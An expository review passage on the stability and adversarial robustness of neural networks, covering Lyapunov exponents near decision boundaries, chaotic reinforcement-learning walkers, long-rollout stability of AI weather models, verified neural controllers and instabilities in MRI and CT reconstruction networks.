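Kent uses the ratio to estimate how far an input is from changing class. Suppose a network with five classes outputs the scores

$$(2.1,\; 0.6,\; 0.1,\; -0.5,\; -1.1).$$

The smallest change to the scores that produces a tie lowers the first by 0.75 and raises the second by 0.75, so that both equal 1.35. Its root-mean-square size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 0.75^2}{5}} \approx 0.474.$$

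(The paper gives 0.4703, apparently a misprint, since its final result agrees with 0.474.) If the network's susceptibility ratio is 25, the estimated radius is $0.474/25 \approx 0.019$.

Apart from the choice of norm, this is the certificate $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$ from the second section, with the susceptibility ratio in place of the Lipschitz constant $L$. The substitution removes the guarantee, because $L$ is a maximum and Kent's number is an average over a sample of attacks. If a network stretches changes by a factor of 5 at one image and 125 at another, the geometric mean is 25. At the second image, a radius based on the measured stretch would be 0.0038, one fifth of the estimate. Even 125 may be too low, because five gradient steps may miss the most harmful change.

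Kent acknowledges that the estimate will be well above the true certified radius, but argues that a network is very probably safe within the estimated radius. The calculation does not provide that probability. The estimate takes little computation even for very large networks and may be useful for ranking similar ones, but finding out whether a particular image is safe still requires an attack or a proof.

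### The same boundary with and without a ridge

Panahi and colleagues prove that two classifiers can have identical decision boundaries and very different patterns of exponents. They consider two equally common classes whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $D$ apart. The best possible boundary is halfway between the centres. At a signed distance $r$ from it, the probability of the positive class is

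$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha r}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{D}{\sigma^2}.$$

A network that minimises the squared error against labels of +1 and −1 learns the average label at each point, so its score is

$$2p - 1 = \tanh(\alpha r/2).$$

The slope of this function is $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\big(1-\tanh^2(\alpha r/2)\big)$, which is largest at the boundary. A network that minimises the cross-entropy learns the logarithm of the odds instead:

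$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha r.$$

This is a straight line with slope $\alpha$. Both scores are zero at $r = 0$, so the two networks make the same prediction for every input and are equally robust. But a map of the exponents has a ridge at the boundary for the first network and is flat for the second.

The ridge returns if one converts the second network's score to a probability before measuring. For $\alpha = 4$, which describes centres 4 apart with a standard deviation of 1, the slopes are:

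| Output measured | Slope at the boundary | Slope at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score, squared error | 2 | 0.14 |
| Score, cross-entropy | 4 | 4 |
| Probability, cross-entropy | 1 | 0.07 |

With three classes, even the probabilities may not have a ridge. Panahi and colleagues place three Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two of the classes, both have the same probability $a$, between 1/3 and 1/2, and the third class has the rest. They prove that the exponent has a peak across the boundary if $a$ is above about 0.379 and a minimum if it is below. The minimum occurs near the point where all three classes meet and the correct answer is most uncertain. A small network trained on 21,000 samples had a minimum at $a = 0.35$ and a peak at $a = 0.40$. At every point of the boundary, the direction of strongest stretching still pointed straight across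 it.

Hidden layers can also have a ridge in the wrong place. In one of the paper's examples, the input has a coordinate $x_1$, the hidden state is

$$\big(\tanh(x_1),\; \tanh(2(x_1 - 1))\big),$$

and the output uses only the first entry. The decision boundary is at $x_1 = 0$, where the hidden layer stretches small changes by a factor of 1.01. At $x_1 = 1$ the factor is 2.04, but nearly all of that stretching is in the second entry, which has no effect on the answer.

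These results assume ideal training on particular distributions, so they do not contradict the ridges that Storm and colleagues found. They do show that to locate a boundary reliably from the exponent, one must also know which layer it describes and how the network learned.

### Exponents of the image itself

In *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) tried to detect attacks using Lyapunov exponents of the input image rather than of the network. They laid the rows of a 28 by 28 MNIST image end to end, treated the 784 pixel values as a time series, and estimated the exponents from that series. They trained a detector on the exponents of ordinary images to flag unusual ones. It caught all 100 attacked images in the test but also wrongly flagged 16.5% of the ordinary images.

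That test used one kind of attack. A detector using four exponents caught 62% to 100% of the altered images from three other kinds, but only 4% of those from a fourth, which concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels.

Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020), in *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, tested the idea on 12 attacks and found a likely reason for the failures. Detection accuracy closely followed the number of pixels an attack changed, and was lower when an attack changed fewer than half of them. Simple image processing could also hide an attack. Equalising the brightness histogram reduced accuracy from 100% to 57.71% for the attack that the first detector had caught every time. Averaged over all attacks and types of processing, accuracy was 91% on MNIST, 81% on small pictures of clothing and 69% on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Digits are probably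 the easiest case because scattered changes stand out against a plain background.

Kent objects to the method on principle. An input's exponents are meaningful only when compared with those of similar inputs, and an image does not become a better starting point for further attacks just because someone has already altered it. The path from the 9 to the 4 supports this, since the exponent was low again at the end. An image's own exponents also don't depend on which network classifies it, but a change that fools one network may not fool another.

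### Combining the exponent with the margin

One of Kent's examples shows why the margin matters. Two networks classify the same input, and an attack of the same size changes their probabilities as follows:

| | Before | After | Change in top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Network 2 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.10 |

Network 1 is three times as sensitive as network 2 but keeps its answer because it started with a much larger margin. Kent uses the example to criticise certified radii, arguing that network 2 is in one sense more robust and that network 1 may be confident only because it overfitted its training data. That is a good reason to distrust a large margin on new inputs. But if robustness means keeping the correct class, network 1 withstood this attack and network 2 did not, which is the opposite of what their sensitivities alone would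 have suggested.

For a network with two classes and a single score $s$, the margin and the exponent combine into an estimate of the distance to the boundary. If the exponent over $k$ layers is $\lambda$, the score changes by up to $e^{k\lambda}$ per unit of input change. If that rate stayed constant, the score would reach zero at a distance of

$$\frac{|s|}{e^{k\lambda}}.$$

Panahi and colleagues call this the linear robustness radius. Its numerator comes from the margin and its denominator from the exponent, and test accuracy measures neither. With more than two classes, the exponent may describe stretching that does not bring the top two scores closer together. The estimate then needs the slope of the gap between those scores.

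The estimate is reliable only if the slope stays nearly constant between the input and the boundary. In the Gaussian example with $\alpha = 4$, at an input whose distance from the boundary is 1, the cross-entropy network has a score of 4 and a slope of 4, so the estimate is $4/4 = 1$, which is correct. The squared-error network has a score of 0.964 and a slope of 0.141 at the same input, so the estimate is $0.964/0.141 \approx 6.8$. This network's slope is much steeper near the boundary than at the input, so an attacker needs to move the input less than a sixth as far as estimated.

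The same problem affects Panahi and colleagues' evidence that controlling the exponents improves robustness. They trained a network with four hidden layers of four neurons each on two interlocking crescents of points. They then trained two copies for another 1,000 passes through the data, one with cross-entropy alone and the other with added penalties on hidden stretching that the score ignores and on changes to the original scores. In the first copy, the hidden layer stretched small changes more at 924 of 4,813 test points than at the nearest point of the boundary. In the second, it did so at six. Test accuracy was almost the same, at 96.94% and 96.96%, but the median linear radius was 0.95 in the first copy and 2.18 in the second.

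Panahi and colleagues interpret the larger radius as improved robustness. But the distance an attacker must cover depends only on where the boundary is, and the penalty on changed scores was meant to keep the boundary in place. Flattening the score away from the boundary increases the linear radius even if the boundary does not move. The two crescents, in their usual scaling, fit into a box about 3 units wide and 1.5 high, with the boundary between them, so half of the points can hardly be more than 2.18 units from it. The experiment shows that training can concentrate stretching near the boundary without lowering accuracy. Panahi and colleagues did not attack either copy, so it is unknown whether the training also made the network harder to fool.

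## Are high-scoring control policies and learned simulators stable over time?

Many high-scoring control policies and learned simulators are not stable over time. In Young and Pugeault's simulations, all three learning algorithms produced chaotic walking and running, even where the scores were close to the maximum. Of eight AI weather models run for two simulated years, only three kept realistic seasons in the air near the ground. But an accurate weather simulator should be chaotic, because small differences in the real atmosphere grow over time.

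### How errors compound

A network tested on recorded data receives a correct input at every step, regardless of its previous output. Tumma and colleagues call this the open-loop setting. In a closed loop, such as control, long simulations or text generation, the network's output affects its next input, and nothing outside the loop corrects its mistakes.

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by $a$ and adds a new error of 0.001. After $t$ steps the error is

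$$0.001\cdot\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}.$$

Suppose a learned simulator adds an error of 0.001 at each step and multiplies its existing error by $a$. With $a = 0.9$, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.01. With $a = 1.1$, it reaches 1.16 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. The one-step error is the same in both cases, so a test of one-step accuracy can't distinguish them. Average reward can hide a control policy's failures too. A policy that scores 1,000 in 95 episodes and zero in five has the same average as one that scores 950 every time.

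A learned policy can destabilize a system that is stable without it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study networks that learn to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. For example, suppose the expert uses $a = -0.8s$ to control the system $s_{t+1} = 0.9s_t + a_t$, and $a = 0.8s$ to control $s_{t+1} = 0.9s_t - a_t$. In both cases, the state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step. If a learner applies the first rule to the second system, the state grows by 70% per step.

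Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, so the paper uses a more elaborate construction, in which a policy that does nothing copies the expert badly and the demonstrations don't reveal which system the learner is in. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that any smooth, deterministic policy can then make larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation did badly. Policies that sample their actions from a diffusion model did better, and better still when they committed to four or eight actions at a time. Taking no action gave larger errors at first but smaller errors than every learned policy by the end.

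The result is a worst case. If the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states, ordinary imitation works with little compounding of errors.

### Chaotic walkers

Young and Pugeault measured the effect in policies trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. They used seven simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up, making a two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. For each task, they trained three policies with each of three algorithms, using a different random seed for each of the three. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn directly from experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of its environment and trains the policy on futures predicted by that model.

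They then estimated the Lyapunov exponents of each controlled system. In the table, "stable" means the largest exponent is negative, and "chaotic" means the largest exponent is positive but the sum of all exponents is negative.

| Tasks | State variables | No actions | SAC and TD3 | Dreamer V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, pole balancing, pole swing-up | 4 | exponent 0 | stable | weakly chaotic |
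| Walker standing, walking and running; cheetah running | 18 | exponent 0 | chaotic | chaotic |

The zeros for uncontrolled systems probably arise because the state includes the body's position along the floor. If one walker lies a millimetre further along than another, the gap stays at a millimetre. The same gap would persist between two moving walkers if their policies ignored position, so the best achievable value on these tasks may be zero rather than a negative number.

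In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of a SAC walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees in either direction. The runs separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed substantially. That timing is plausible given the measured exponents. Dreamer V3's exponent on the same task was 0.161 per step, which doubles a gap every 4.3 steps and would increase a gap of 0.0005 degrees to about 1.6 degrees in 50 steps.

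### Does chaos make a walker fall?

Two walkers can be out of step, with very different joint angles at any given moment, and both walk well. A constant lag between two regular gaits neither grows nor shrinks, so it would not produce a positive Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that the strides themselves vary irregularly, but an irregular walker can still stay upright and keep up its speed.

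Young and Pugeault therefore computed a separate exponent for the reward, treating the sequence of rewards as a system with one variable. This exponent was negative for all the algorithms on the three simple tasks. The objection is right for Dreamer V3 on these tasks, because its states were weakly chaotic and diverged while its rewards did not. The reward exponent was positive on the four walking and running tasks.

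That answers only part of the objection. If the reward varies a little within each stride, the rewards of two good walkers that are out of step will also diverge slightly. Total reward over an episode is better evidence. Young and Pugeault pushed one SAC walker in a fixed direction by varying amounts at the start, and some of these pushes greatly reduced its total reward, although it did well on average. This was a single policy, and they don't report how often such failures occur across tasks. The scores they plot for the trained policies are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a policy that fell over in a fifth of its episodes could score almost the same as one that never fell.

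### Training against divergence

To make policies less chaotic, Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training. The learned environment model is random, so it can imagine several futures from the same state. The penalty measures how far these spread apart:

1. Encode the current state three times, drawing a separate random sample each time.
2. For each copy, let the policy choose an action and let the model predict what follows.
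3. Compute the variance across the three predicted states $S_t$ and across the model's three internal states $H_t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 over a short horizon of $T$ steps and add up the variances.

The policy then minimises

$$\text{Dreamer V3's usual loss} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t)+\mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big].$$

This sum is a proxy for the Lyapunov exponent. It also includes spread from randomness in the model and the policy, and its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the model's predictions. The table gives averages over three seeds, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

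| Task | Reward, usual | Reward, with penalty | Exponent, usual | Exponent, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 880.5 | 0.0326 | −0.0275 |
| Pole balancing | 978.6 | 970.5 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Pole swing-up | 781.4 | 866.4 | 0.0149 | 0.0235 |
| Walker standing | 973.0 | 961.6 | 0.1688 | 0.0654 |
| Walker walking | 948.6 | 950.7 | 0.1614 | 0.1405 |
| Walker running | 646.3 | 698.4 | 0.1345 | 0.1106 |
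| Cheetah running | 737.7 | 675.2 | 0.0337 | 0.0283 |

The exponent fell on six tasks and rose on one, with little overall loss of reward, but most policies remained chaotic. For the walking task, a gap of $10^{-4}$ would take about 66 steps instead of 57 to grow to 1, a small delay in an episode of 1,000 steps. For standing, the time increases much more, from 55 steps to 141.

Young and Pugeault also added Gaussian noise to every observation on six of the tasks. The penalty clearly improved the reward on four and made little difference on walker standing and cheetah running. It helped on pole swing-up even though the exponent had risen there, but not on walker standing, where the exponent had fallen most. The penalty seems to help against noise, but perhaps not by lowering the exponent. Young and Pugeault didn't run a worst-case attack, so the experiment doesn't measure adversarial robustness.

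### Simulators that freeze or blow up

A learned simulator predicts the next state of a physical system and then takes its own prediction as input. In *A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems*, Balogh, Saint-Martin and Ribes reproduced the instability typical of such simulators in a small system. They extended the Lorenz 63 model, a standard three-equation example of chaos, to more variables. Networks trained on a single long run easily imitated the original model but became unstable on the extended one, more often as the number of variables grew.

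Training on states from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads points evenly over the range of every variable, solved the problem. This probably helped because a single run visits only a thin part of the space of possible states. A small error can push the simulation outside that part, where the network has seen no examples and nothing brings the state back. Simchowitz and colleagues' condition that demonstrations be spread out has the same effect.

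*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) tests eight full-size models over two simulated years, or 2,920 steps of six hours. Most were built for forecasts of up to 15 days. The table shows how many days passed before each model's simulated temperature two metres above the ground failed in either of two ways. A blow-up is exponential growth of the extreme values somewhere on the globe. A loss of seasons means the large-scale pattern no longer follows the calendar.

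| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | none | none |
| SFNO | none | none |
| DLESyM | none | none |
| Pangu-Weather | none | 126 |
| GraphCast | 370 | 156 |
| AIFS | 268 | 516 |
| FourCastNet | 10 | 15 |
| FuXi | 5 | 109 |

Other variables sometimes failed sooner. In AIFS, the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface blew up after 21 days. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but it settled into a global state that no longer changed, probably because it receives no information about the date.

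One-step error was a poor predictor of long-term stability. Lehmann and colleagues trained small versions of SFNO and Aurora without certain skip connections, which carry information past intermediate layers. Error on validation data rose by only about 5% for SFNO and 11% for Aurora, but the altered SFNO stopped reproducing the seasonal pattern in ground temperature after 78 days, and the altered Aurora did so after eight.

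Lehmann and colleagues call a run stable if it stays realistic, even if small differences don't die out. They added heavy noise to the starting weather and compared the result with a clean run. Aurora and SFNO first removed much of the noise, so the gap between the runs shrank for a few days. It then grew again as the two runs developed different but plausible weather. Aurora also produced realistic weather after starting from a picture of a cat. Part of this resilience comes from the date given to the model. When Aurora was given January weather with a June date, it switched to June conditions within days.

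Taking fewer steps is one way to avoid the feedback. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used an existing model to generate more than 10,000 years of synthetic climate data, then trained a second model on that data to make a long-range forecast in a single step. After being adapted to real data, the second model forecast weeks ahead about as skilfully as the European weather centre's system.

### When a simulator should be chaotic

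Small differences in the real atmosphere grow, and smaller ones grow faster, so a faithful simulator should show the same behavior. In an ordinary chaotic system whose differences double every day, each thousandfold cut in the initial difference extends prediction by about ten days. In the atmosphere, tiny differences first grow very quickly in storm clouds and then spread to larger scales. Each further cut adds less time, and predictions fail after about two weeks however good the starting data. Meteorologists call this property, which is stronger than ordinary chaos, the butterfly effect.

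Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran six AI models from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based model with a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance in wind between runs grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such rapid growth. Some other AI models did, but it was rounding noise. The growth was spread evenly over the globe instead of following the rain, and in two models it vanished when Selz and Craig ran them on a CPU instead of a GPU. After two days, all the models, physical and learned, had similar growth rates, so the AI models are chaotic at large scales and lack only the fast early growth. All the runs began on 26 June 2021.

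Newer models are designed to generate many possible forecasts. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four of them with a physics-based system, again from 26 June 2021. At scales of thousands of kilometres, the spread between forecasts grew realistically. At about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with as much spread as that scale can hold, so the test could not show whether a smaller spread would have grown. The spread in the fourth model, NeuralGCM-ENS, started at less than a tenth of that level and did not grow.

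Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing error growth to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a simplified atmosphere with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on all the variables at the finest time step reproduced the system's Lyapunov exponents fairly well. When a network was trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, its largest exponent was about eight times too small, but its forecasts of those variables were about seven times more accurate. It had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their rapid error growth.

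The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacked the early burst. In the one-hour version, differences between runs grew rapidly at first, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and can accumulate more of its own errors. Its early growth also did not always follow the rain, and at the smallest scales the differences between runs became larger than is physically possible.

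Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict past weather. When a physical system with friction is run backwards in time, errors that would normally shrink grow instead, so even small errors should quickly become large. Their network's backcasts were still useful for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts, so the system it had learned was evidently smoother than the atmosphere.

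Whether artificially slow error growth is a defect depends on the simulator's purpose. It is an advantage for forecasting next week's weather, but it can be misleading for estimating how uncertain a forecast is. No one expects a climate simulator to match the weather on a particular day decades ahead, so researchers compare averages, trends and variability. Yet *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that most step-by-step AI climate models train on forecast errors over only a few days.

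In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight learned climate models over 1979 to 2024, giving each model the observed sea temperatures. The models reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming trend. When the team raised sea temperatures by 2 or 4 degrees, beyond anything in the training data, the models' predictions diverged from one another. A model that stays realistic over a 46-year historical run may therefore still be unreliable for a warmer climate.

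### Proving that a controller is stable

Controllers often do have a fixed target, such as an upright pole, and engineers want proof that the system will return to it. The usual tool is a Lyapunov function $V$, which, despite the name, is different from a Lyapunov exponent. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. As Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, if $g$ is one step of the controlled system and

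$$V(g(x)) < V(x)$$

for every state $x$ other than the target in a region that the system never leaves, then every run that starts there ends at the target. For a system that shrinks its state to $0.8x$ at each step, $V(x) = x^2$ works, since $V$ falls to 64% of its value each time. For a learned controller, $V$ is usually a second network. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which also certifies image classifiers, then bounds the change in $V$ over a box of states and splits the box wherever the bound is too loose.

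In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers* (2025), Li, Zhong and colleagues trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for systems of increasing size.

| State variables | System | Strongest check passed | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pendulum and three others | full proof | 3 to 4 seconds |
| 4 | pole on a cart | full proof | 21 hours |
| 6 | drone in a vertical plane | proof that the drone never leaves a certain region; no violation of the full condition found by attack | 58 hours for the proof |
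| 12 | drone in three dimensions | over a million simulated runs, all of which reached the target | – |

The full proofs exclude a small region around the target, so they guarantee that the system gets close and stays close. For the 12-variable drone, longer attacks still often found states where $V$ did not decrease, even though every sampled run succeeded.

Work from 2026 covers systems of similar size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtained a formal certificate for a controller that keeps an iron ball floating in a magnetic field, a system with three state variables. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) builds the requirement that $V$ be positive into the network, so there is less to prove, but it leaves larger systems to future work. The stability benchmark in the 2026 verification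 competition, described by Ladner and colleagues, uses the drone in a vertical plane. It replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof applies to the approximation, and the drone may behave differently.

Young and Pugeault's walkers have 18 state variables. Halving the range of every variable splits a four-variable box into 16 pieces and an 18-variable box into 262,144. A walker also has no single state to return to, so its Lyapunov function would have to measure the distance from a whole cycle of movement.

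## Do accurate image-reconstruction networks stay accurate under small changes?

Some accurate image-reconstruction networks stay accurate when their measurements change slightly, while others produce badly wrong images. In experiments, networks trained on noisy measurements have been about as robust as classical methods. But if a scan barely records the difference between two images, no stable method can recover both accurately.

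### Filling in a scan

An MRI scanner measures how strongly each spatial frequency, a pattern of regular stripes, is present in an image. A computer then works backwards to the picture. If the vector $x$ holds the image's $N$ pixels, the scanner delivers $m$ measurements

$$y = Ax + e,$$

where the matrix $A$ describes the scanner and $e$ is noise. Recovering $x$ from $y$ is called an inverse problem. CT scanning leads to another, in which the measurements record how much X-rays weaken along different lines through the body.

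Scanners often take far fewer measurements than there are pixels, which saves time. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 unknowns, and a scan at a quarter of the full rate provides 16,384 measurements. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* explains that such measurements generally don't determine the image, even without noise. Any two images that fit them exactly differ by a member of the null space of $A$, the set of images whose measurements are all zero. In this example, the null space has 49,152 dimensions.

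Reconstruction methods have to fill in what the scan doesn't measure. Sparse regularisation, a family of classical methods, chooses the simplest image that fits the measurements. Total-variation minimisation, for example, chooses the one whose brightness changes least between neighbouring pixels. A neural network instead learns from example scans what images usually look like. Its output is an image rather than a class label, so instability appears as errors in the image, and the natural measure of these errors is the distance between the reconstruction and the true image.

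### Three tests on six networks

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, tested six published networks in three ways. They used gradient ascent to search for tiny perturbations that changed the reconstruction as much as possible. They added small but visible details (playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT") to stand in for features such as a tumour. They also changed the number of measurements without retraining the networks. In the table, a dash marks a combination that the paper's main text does not discuss.

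| Network | Scan it was built for | Tiny perturbations | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% of frequencies | severe errors | preserved | better image |
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | severe errors | preserved | not possible |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15% | severe errors | partly lost | no improvement |
| Med 50 | CT, 50 lines | moderate errors | – | worse image |
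| Ell 50 | CT, 50 lines | – | vanished | much worse image |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | badly blurred | worse image |

The smallest perturbation of Deep MRI's input was invisible, but it caused false structures that a doctor could not easily dismiss. With AUTOMAP, a heart symbol in a brain image faded and finally disappeared as the perturbation grew. Ell 50 was trained only on images of ellipses, which may explain why it erased the symbols. However, Deep MRI was also trained without symbols or text, and it preserved them.

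The third result is the most surprising, since extra measurements can only add information. A likely explanation is that these networks clean up a rough first reconstruction. Ell 50 and Med 50 learned to remove the streaks that appear with 50 lines of data, and with more lines they may still correct for streaks that are no longer there. This matters because some MRI machines let the operator change the sampling rate for every scan.

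Antun and colleagues gave the same perturbed data to a sparse-regularisation method, and its reconstructions were hardly affected. They concluded that the instability came from the networks and not the inverse problem. But they had designed the perturbations to disrupt the networks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the sparse-regularisation method would perform under perturbations designed to disrupt it.

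### Why accuracy can force instability

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, trace the instability to the null space, which is also called the kernel. Suppose a method $\Psi$ recovers an image $x$ from its measurements $Ax$ with error $\eta_1$, and another image $x'$ from $Ax'$ with error $\eta_2$. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x-x'\| \le \eta_1 + \|\Psi(Ax)-\Psi(Ax')\| + \eta_2 .$$

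The two reconstructions are therefore at least $\|x-x'\|-\eta_1-\eta_2$ apart. Dividing by the distance between the measurements gives a lower bound on the method's Lipschitz constant:

$$L \ge \frac{\|x-x'\|-\eta_1-\eta_2}{\|Ax-Ax'\|}.$$

If two images are 1 apart and their measurements are 0.01 apart, a method that recovers both perfectly must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. With an error of 0.05 on each image, the constant must still be at least 90. This bound applies to any reconstruction method, whether or not it uses a neural network.

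It also limits how accurate a stable method can be. If $L = 10$, the two errors must add up to at least $1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.9$, so at least one of them is 0.45 or more.

Let $x$ be an image of a healthy brain and $x'$ the same image with a tumour. If the noise equals $A(x'-x)$, the healthy brain produces the same measurements as $x'$ would without noise, so a method that recovers $x'$ accurately will show a tumour that isn't there. The opposite noise makes a real tumour disappear from the reconstruction. Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated both errors with a network they had trained to recover a particular pair of images. The tumour had size 0.4 but changed the measurements by only 0.0056, so perfect recovery of both images would need a Lipschitz constant of about 72.

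Sparse regularisation was stable on this pair, which prevented a false alarm for the healthy patient, but its reconstruction left out the sick patient's tumour.

Gottschling and colleagues also argue that harmful perturbations are not rare. They prove that every such perturbation is surrounded by a ball of others, so random noise has some chance of landing in it. That chance can be tiny because, as with image classifiers, random noise usually has to be far larger than a targeted perturbation to do the same damage. Their experiment is more worrying than the theorem because ordinary Gaussian noise made Deep MRI produce a false dark area, and in one of the three examples they had sampled the noise only once.

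Several obvious remedies don't solve the problem. Requiring the reconstruction to agree with the measurements doesn't help, because perfect reconstructions of $x$ and $x'$ already agree with their own measurements. Adding training images may only add more pairs that the scan can hardly distinguish. Training with many random sampling patterns doesn't remove the null space of the one pattern used in a given scan. Deep MRI's training included such patterns, which may be why it improved with more measurements, but it was still highly unstable under tiny perturbations.

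### Networks that held up under attack

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, trained more than 25 networks and compared them with total-variation minimisation, a classical method. They attacked both the networks and the classical method with perturbations designed for each, which the earlier tests had not done. To attack the classical method, they computed gradients through the steps of its solver.

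The tasks ranged from one-dimensional signals to real knee scans with 17,178 measurements for 102,400 pixels. In every task, at least one standard network matched or exceeded total-variation minimisation in robustness to worst-case noise. On the knee scans, the networks were more accurate with and without noise. Worst-case noise did more damage than random noise of the same size, by a similar margin for the networks and total-variation minimisation. The review *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* describes a separate study by Darestani and colleagues that also found classical methods sensitive to small perturbations and networks more robust.

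Large perturbations did produce false details. With 8% adversarial noise, one network's reconstruction contained ellipses that weren't in the original picture. The same ellipses appeared when Genzel and colleagues applied total-variation minimisation to the same measurements, because the attack had put evidence for them into the data.

The sampling pattern also affected robustness. For another set of knee scans, Genzel and colleagues measured about 23% of the frequencies along parallel lines, instead of 17% along lines through the centre. Although this gave more data, small perturbations now caused line-shaped errors with both a network and the classical method. This fits the kernel argument, because the parallel pattern barely records certain vertical features.

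These attacks may have missed the worst perturbations, so the worst-case errors could be larger than those measured. Averaging the error over all pixels can also hide an error at a tiny lesion. And a stable reconstruction doesn't protect a classifier that takes it as input. When Genzel and colleagues added a digit classifier after the reconstruction step, attacks made it mislabel digits with every reconstruction method, although people could still recognise the reconstructed digits.

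### Noise in training

Genzel and colleagues attribute much of their networks' robustness to random noise they added to the training measurements. Without it, one network's error rose sharply at about 15% worst-case noise. They suggest that missing training noise could explain the earlier failures, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AUTOMAP was among the least stable networks even though, according to Antun and colleagues, its training data contained noise.

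The two-image example shows how training noise helps. Suppose the images are equally common and 1 apart, their measurements are 0.01 apart, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.05 affects the direction between them. A network that minimises the mean squared error learns the average of the two images, weighted by how probable each is given the measurements. As the measurements move from one image's towards the other's, this average changes at a rate of at most

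$$\frac{1 \times 0.01}{4 \times 0.05^2} = 1,$$

compared with 100 for perfect recovery. The price is that the network outputs an almost even blend of the two images, with an error of about 0.5 on each. Training noise therefore doesn't contradict the kernel bound. It teaches the network not to try to recover what the scan can't reliably show.

In *To Be or Not to Be Stable, That Is the Question*, Evangelista, Loli Piccolomini and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off for deblurring photographs, a task with as many measurements as pixels. The blur leaves a trace of every detail, but some traces are so faint that undoing the blur greatly amplifies noise. To stabilise a network, they first ran three steps of a classical algorithm, which suppresses noise, and then gave the network the result.

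The table converts their accuracy and stability constants into the approximate worst error on 1,111 test images. Noise levels are standard deviations per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

| Network | Noise in training | Error without test noise | Error at noise 0.01 | Error at noise 0.025 | Error at noise 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | 8.3 | 102 | – | – |
| Stabilised | none | 16.2 | 16.6 | – | – |
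| Plain | 0.025 | 14.1 | – | 14.7 | 41.0 |
| Stabilised | 0.025 | 16.5 | – | 17.0 | 36.4 |

An error of 102 is as large as the difference between a black picture and a uniform mid-grey one. Stabilising the network prevents errors this large but doubles the error on clean data. Training with noise alone gives most of the same benefit with less added error on clean data, and adding the stabiliser helps only when the test noise is well above the training level. Evangelista and colleagues tested only random noise, so a targeted attack could cause larger errors.

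### Stable networks that no algorithm can find

Even when an accurate, stable network exists, training may be unable to produce it. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, prove that for any whole numbers $K > 2$ and $L$ there are well-conditioned problems for which accurate networks exist, but all of the following hold:

- No training algorithm, even one that uses random numbers, can compute a network correct to $K$ digits with probability greater than one half.
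- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to $K-1$ digits, but any such algorithm needs arbitrarily many training examples.
- Some algorithm can compute a network correct to $K-2$ digits from at most $L$ examples.

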